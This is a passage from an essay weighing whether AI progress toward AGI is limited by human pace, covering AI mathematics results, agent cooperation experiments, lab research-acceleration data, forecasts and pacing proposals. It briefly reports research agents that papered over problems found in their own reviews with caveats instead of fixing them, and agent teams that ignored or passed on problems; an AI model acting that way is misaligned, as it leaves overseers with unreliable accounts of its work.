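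Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, looked for new ideas more directly. They tested whether models could discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is a hard test, and most human researchers would probably fail it too. But the models fell far short even though they could check their ideas against the scores that machine-learning experiments produce, and such checks help only if some of the ideas are good.

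The claim about culture is more convincing for open-ended research than for mathematics. People became good at open-ended research through long experience of what tends to go wrong, and through institutions in which others look for their mistakes. Models' training data describes all this, but they don't reliably act on it. How much time this adds depends on how quickly experiments produce results. A drug trial may take years no matter who designs it, while a flawed computer experiment can be rerun the same afternoon.

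### Building on what machines find

Culture accumulates only if later generations keep enough of what earlier ones learned. Suppose that each generation keeps a share *r* of the existing stock of knowledge and adds an amount *a*. The stock then stops growing at

*a*/(1 − *r*).

If each generation keeps 90 per cent of the knowledge it inherits, the total can never exceed ten generations' worth of discoveries. At 99 per cent the limit is a hundred generations' worth, and at 100 per cent there is no limit. The Polar Inuit lost their kayaks because the share of knowledge passed on fell suddenly when the people who could make them died.

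Machines have an advantage here, since engineers can copy weights exactly. But a discovery a model makes in one conversation doesn't change its weights, so it is lost unless someone saves it in notes, a shared library or the training data for the next model. Mathematics now has a good way to save and share discoveries. According to the joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge's proof depends directly only on Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people have translated into Lean over many years. The communities behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof within about a day, using several independent checking programs. Any later system can rely on the theorem without repeating the work.

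Mathematicians had already proved many results that hold if the Riemann hypothesis, or a more general version of it, is true. Those that depend only on the original hypothesis became unconditional as soon as the proof was certified. Alpöge says the method also proves the general version, which Keating calls vastly more important.

Mathematicians have also made a short series of discoveries about fluids, each building on the one before. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa showed that the equations for a moving fluid can break down when a rough outside force acts on it. By September 2026 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with much help from language models, had extended this to smooth forces. In November they posted a 79-page paper on a fluid with no outside force, which Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes as starting calm and reaching infinite speed. Two of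 these steps took only months, but people were involved in all of them, so this is evidence that AI can speed up a human tradition, and weaker evidence that it could sustain one alone.

It is harder to build on a result that nobody understands. The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines of code, and Alpöge has admitted that it is "full of garbage". No human-readable version exists. Several newspapers reported a 250,000-page version, but Alpöge later said this figure was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, says mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what it is.

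For most of history, people have used culture they didn't understand. A cook can make manioc safe without knowing about cyanide, and a mathematician can use the Riemann hypothesis without following its proof. But someone who doesn't know which steps of a method matter can't tell which to change to improve it. Alpöge suspects much of his code will turn out to be unnecessary. By contrast, Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through the Aaronson-Ambainis proof and understood it.

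The volume of AI-produced work can make errors harder to catch. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, describes how OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results on a single day in October, and some of the papers later needed correcting or withdrawing. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, according to figures cited by Quanta Magazine. Future models will train on this material, so its mistakes could spread along with its discoveries. Formal checking prevents most of this in mathematics, but fields without it rely on reviewers, who can read only so much.

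### Cultures made up of AI agents

None of these examples shows a population of machines building up a culture by itself. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tried to produce one on a small scale in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents played a game in which a player can give resources to another, who receives twice the amount given up. Everyone ends up richer if everyone gives, but each player does better by keeping what it has. After each generation the richest half survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous and ended up with the most resources. Groups running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse, and those on OpenAI's GPT-4o did worst.

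So agents can pass on a useful practice and improve it over several generations, though whether they do depends heavily on the model. But the game has a best possible outcome, in which everyone gives everything, and once agents reach it they have nothing more to discover.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random from groups of 24 to 200 and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent could remember only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a single name without central direction. A small group of agents that always used a different name could sometimes switch the rest of the group to that name. The experiment shows how a convention can form among machines, but no name was better than another, so the groups reached agreement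 without accumulating anything else.

These agents ran on models that are now well out of date, and a population of agents running on current models might do more. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe compounding innovation, in which each solution creates the next problem worth solving. This would need a task that always left room for improvement, and agents that reliably kept the improvements and discarded the mistakes.

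Larger groups don't automatically do this better. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of agents can behave less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which also affects people. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which users shared resources. Users as a group did worse when each had a separate agent than when one agent served them all.

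Both studies are about safety and fairness more than discovery, but a team that stops checking will also pass on more errors. Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, as did having a coordinator publish safety rules. People worked out long ago that a shared task needs someone responsible for it. The researchers could assign that role, so the agents didn't have to rediscover the need for it through generations of failed teams.

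## What the arguments imply for the pace of AI development

Of the three claims behind the long-timescale view, joint development is the easiest to test against current events because it concerns how people and machines work together now. Whether people set the pace, as this claim holds, depends on how long the human part of each round takes (*h*) and whether machines can take it over. AI companies are the best place to look for evidence because they use new models in their own research before anyone else gets them, and any time the models save brings the next one sooner.

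### What OpenAI's agents do without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share completed rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

The figures behind these averages vary widely by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's breakdown with further figures from its research, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories may overlap.

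| Kind of work | Estimated share that agents complete unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Agents fail at three quarters of the tasks that involve writing code to serve models, so the speed of this work still depends on engineers. But each task takes an engineer hours or days. A long series of these tasks could delay a model by months, though a delay of decades seems unlikely.

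The rise in the success rate since March may also overstate how much the agents have improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers learn what agents are bad at and stop giving them that work, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same.

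People also supply most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had the main idea but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

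### Choosing which experiments to run

As agents take over more of the coding, more of the human work is deciding what to try. AI researchers call this skill research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of it, how well a model designs experiments and learns from them once someone has given it a problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI development, on topics such as selecting training data and predicting human preferences. A model or a human expert described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent carried it out, so nobody could do better by writing better code. Each attempt could use one AI chip for up to 40 hours. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

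The score is a ratio of computing times. If the best expert needed 20 hours to reach a result that a model reached in 10, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The leading models' scores doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and have doubled about every three months since then.

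If this result carried over to real research, people would be losing one of their main advantages. But it may not carry over. The problems came with a quick and reliable way to score each attempt, which researchers at the frontier often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested did about half as well, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Nobody asked the models to decide which problems were worth solving. The models also improved much more slowly at going beyond an expert's result than at reaching it efficiently. The quality of their final results doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

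Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model label 540 of the submissions by how new they were, and it found none with a component missing from the existing literature. The human experts' submissions had no such component either, so the result isn't clear evidence of a limit specific to machines. About 92 per cent of the experts' submissions used or combined known methods unchanged, and the other 8 per cent modified one.

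Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, got less impressive results from a test in which models had to think of the experiments themselves and then rank them. Six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. AI judges rated 194 of these sound, valuable and new. But there was little evidence that the models could tell which of their ideas to pursue, because a model's top-ranked experiment was not clearly better than the one it had written down first.

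*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by a Princeton team on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, describes the most realistic test. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave each question to an agent with thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days to work. The researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When they found problems through their own automated reviews, they added caveats instead of fixing the problems. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

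Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading a machine's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. But the failures resemble those Epoch AI found when it gave models its own research tasks. People still have to choose the problem, notice when an approach isn't working and decide whether a result means anything. For a whole research project, *h* can therefore be months.

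### From faster researchers to faster research

If people alone set the pace, better AI tools wouldn't speed up AI research. The best evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of AI ability have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which Anthropic's researchers use mainly as an assistant.

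The size of the effect is uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true acceleration could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and that about 80 per cent of it is due to AI. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

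OpenAI's own figures suggest a much smaller change. Its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch AI's index, which is 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, though, they could fit with a company that moves only twice as fast. Suppose that a share *u* of the original work now runs *s* times faster and the rest runs at its old speed. The whole process then runs faster by a factor of

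1/((1 − *u*) + *u*/*s*).

If the accelerated part of the process runs 12 times as fast (*s* = 12) and the whole process runs twice as fast, the accelerated part took up about 55 per cent of the original time (*u*). The other 45 per cent, which includes waiting for computers as well as human work, would then take up most of the remaining time. Making the accelerated part instantaneous would raise the overall speedup only from 2 to 2.2 times.

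This is a modest form of the pace thesis, and it may well describe AI companies now. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) explains that tasks which are hard to automate could limit OpenAI's progress as they take up more of researchers' time. But *u* can grow. If AI sped up 90 per cent of the original work by the same factor of 12, the whole process would run 5.7 times as fast. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, although it changed its mind several times during the study and isn't confident in the conclusion.

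People could delay AGI by centuries only if some part of AI research still had to be done by humans and was extremely slow. The human work that OpenAI, METR and the Princeton team describe takes between a few hours and a few months.

### Capability, diffusion and social adjustment

The argument that technologies spread at human speed is mostly about how quickly people adopt a technology and how quickly laws, jobs and institutions adjust to it. People may slow both without slowing improvement in what the best AI systems can do.

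Scientific publishing shows how much the three can differ in pace. Many researchers post their papers on the preprint server arXiv before other scientists review them. AI can now help to write a paper quickly, and researchers have been quick to use it. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The people who screen them had trouble keeping up and reported more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) describes the limit as a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

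Human review limits how fast science can absorb this work, but it hasn't stopped the models from improving or researchers from using them. The limit is evidence about how fast society adjusts, and doesn't show that AGI is far off.

AI can also spread quickly where people don't have to reorganise much. The typical OpenAI researcher's agents did half a working day's work each day in May and 5.7 working days' work by October. By contrast, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports disappointing results from a trial that let Walmart customers buy things through OpenAI's chatbot. The article estimates that even if AI stopped improving today, its effects would take more than a decade to work through institutions and labour markets. This is one columnist's judgement, but it fits the history of electricity. The estimate is consistent with AGI arriving in 2028 or in 2100.

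### When forecasters expect AGI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes the most detailed forecast of a short timeline to advanced AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

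The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In February 2026 it estimated that progress had been about two thirds as fast as in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and moved its forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave dates only slightly earlier than the previous forecasts.

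METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the big change in November. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

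The group reached its new dates by several methods, including extrapolating recent trends in research taste, in staff reports of their own productivity, and in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated. The results range from early 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use data from the same company over the same few months. The group also says its explanation of why its earlier model failed is preliminary.

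Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. His latest estimate is a 65% chance that it arrives before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). He has expected something like this around 2028 for well over a decade, and he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had based the forecast on the exponential growth of computing power and data.

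Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis sets a higher bar, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he expects such a system within two to three years and that his estimate keeps moving closer. Hassabis has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This would be a good test of the culture claim because the model would start with everything Einstein could have read by then and would have to add a major discovery.

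Patel used to think superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says the speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a November debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

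| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | Forecast in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
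| Patel | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Some of the disagreement comes from these definitions. Legg and Erdil could both be right if minimal AGI arrived in 2027 and full automation in 2040. But they disagree about how quickly the first would lead to the second.

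The forecasters base these dates on recent trends in AI, and they disagree mainly about whether those trends will continue and what the trends measure. None of their published reasons involves how long evolution or human culture took. Erdil has used the history of evolution to predict the order in which AI will automate jobs, but that argument gives no dates.

The sceptics don't rely on those timescales either. The Princeton team bases its case on what agents did in its own tests. It argues that tests with easily checked answers have made automated AI research seem closer than it is. Brooks, who predicts the latest date for AGI of anyone discussed here, bases his forecasts on how slowly he has seen robots and driverless cars reach the market.

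### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes's rule gives a way to work out how much the results of 2026 should change the mind of someone who takes the long-timescale view seriously. The new odds of that view against the alternative equal the old odds multiplied by how likely the view made the evidence, compared with the alternative. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone gave the long-timescale view a probability of 20 per cent and the near-term view 80 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. By the end of the year, AI had proved several famous conjectures and was finishing nearly half of OpenAI's shorter research tasks unaided. If such results had a 5 per cent chance under the long-timescale view and a 50 per cent chance under the near-term view, the odds fall by a factor of ten, to 1 to 40. The probability of the long-timescale view is then 1/41,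 or about 2.4 per cent.

A defender of the coevolution view might reply that it never implied anything about mathematics or software. Perhaps machines can do well wherever people have left a written record and a computer can check the answer, and only the rest of human intelligence takes centuries. This milder version predicts the results of 2026 as well as the near-term view does, so those results leave its probability at 20 per cent. But it rules out much less in the near future, since AI could still prove theorems, write most software and automate a good deal of AI research within a few years. A government would have to prepare for nearly the same things over the next five years whether or not it accepted this version.

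The defender also needs to have given the milder version that 20 per cent before seeing the results. Suppose instead that the original probability was split evenly between the milder version and a strict one, in which machines have to repeat the history before they can do any expert work.

| View | Probability before 2026 | Chance it gave to 2026's results | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
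| Strict long-timescale view | 10% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Milder long-timescale view | 10% | 50% | 11% |
| Near-term view | 80% | 50% | 88% |

The combined probability of the two long-timescale views falls from 20 to about 12 per cent. Anyone who afterwards assigns the whole 20 per cent to the milder version is pretending to have held that version from the start.

It would also be a mistake to multiply the odds by one tenth for every theorem. The same improvements in models and training contributed to all the proofs, so after the first one the others were much less surprising, whichever view is correct. Treating three proofs as separate evidence would cut the original 20 per cent to about 0.025 per cent, which is too low.

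Later evidence could still make the milder version more probable. Suppose AI had an 80 per cent chance of still failing at open-ended research in 2032 if the milder version were true, but only a 20 per cent chance if the near-term view were true. If AI did still fail then, the odds in favour of the milder version would quadruple, and someone who had thought it 20 per cent likely would now think it 50 per cent likely.

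### Expecting fast progress and wanting it slower

Forecasting how fast AI can develop is separate from deciding how fast it should. Someone who believes the pace thesis may see no need for a policy limiting the pace, because they expect people to keep AI at a speed they can follow even without one. Someone who rejects the thesis has more reason to want a deliberate limit, since machines might otherwise change faster than people can adapt.

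Many people inside AI companies seem to reason in this second way. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signers write that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, points out that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

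They turned to the government partly because each company fears falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each is better off continuing development, whatever the others do.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that companies must slow it down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He added that progress "will still seem fast". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him, while President Trump rejected the idea and China's leader called it a "Cold War playbook".

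On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train or internally use advanced models.
- Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
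- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop a stronger one.
- They would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The waiting period comes closest to the idea of joint development. It would legally require human work in each round of AI research, even if that work were no longer needed. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first.

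David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, had already objected to the September essay. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that they can slow down whenever they like. He would support a slowdown if their unreleased models are dangerous, but says they don't need a new approval process or an exemption from competition law to do it. He also thinks they have commercial reasons to be careful, because they could face huge damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. If they demand their preferred rules first, he will conclude that they want "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect them from competitors. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he used the same phrase about the November plan.

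Sacks is right that a leading company can act alone, as Anthropic's delay shows, but one company's delay may achieve very little. The AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this one will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Sacks could reply that the two leading companies should agree to slow down together. A forecast of AGI can't show whether they could do that without breaking competition law, or whether anyone else would then catch up.

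Other critics think the November plan is too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of Amodei's proposals but doubts that the risk reports and tests would have much force, because a company that wanted to get around them probably could.

The waiting periods under discussion would delay AI by far less than the timescales of evolution or culture. If reaching AGI takes ten more generations of models, waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add at most about two and a half years, and Anthropic's 14 days would add less than five months. A century's delay would require waiting ten years per model. The actual delay from the proposed waits would probably be shorter than these estimates, because companies can do other work while they wait.

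A limit on AI development, however long it lasted, would also make later evidence harder to interpret. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If governments did slow it down and AGI arrived in 2045, nobody could tell from the date alone whether AGI had needed that long or the slowdown had delayed it.
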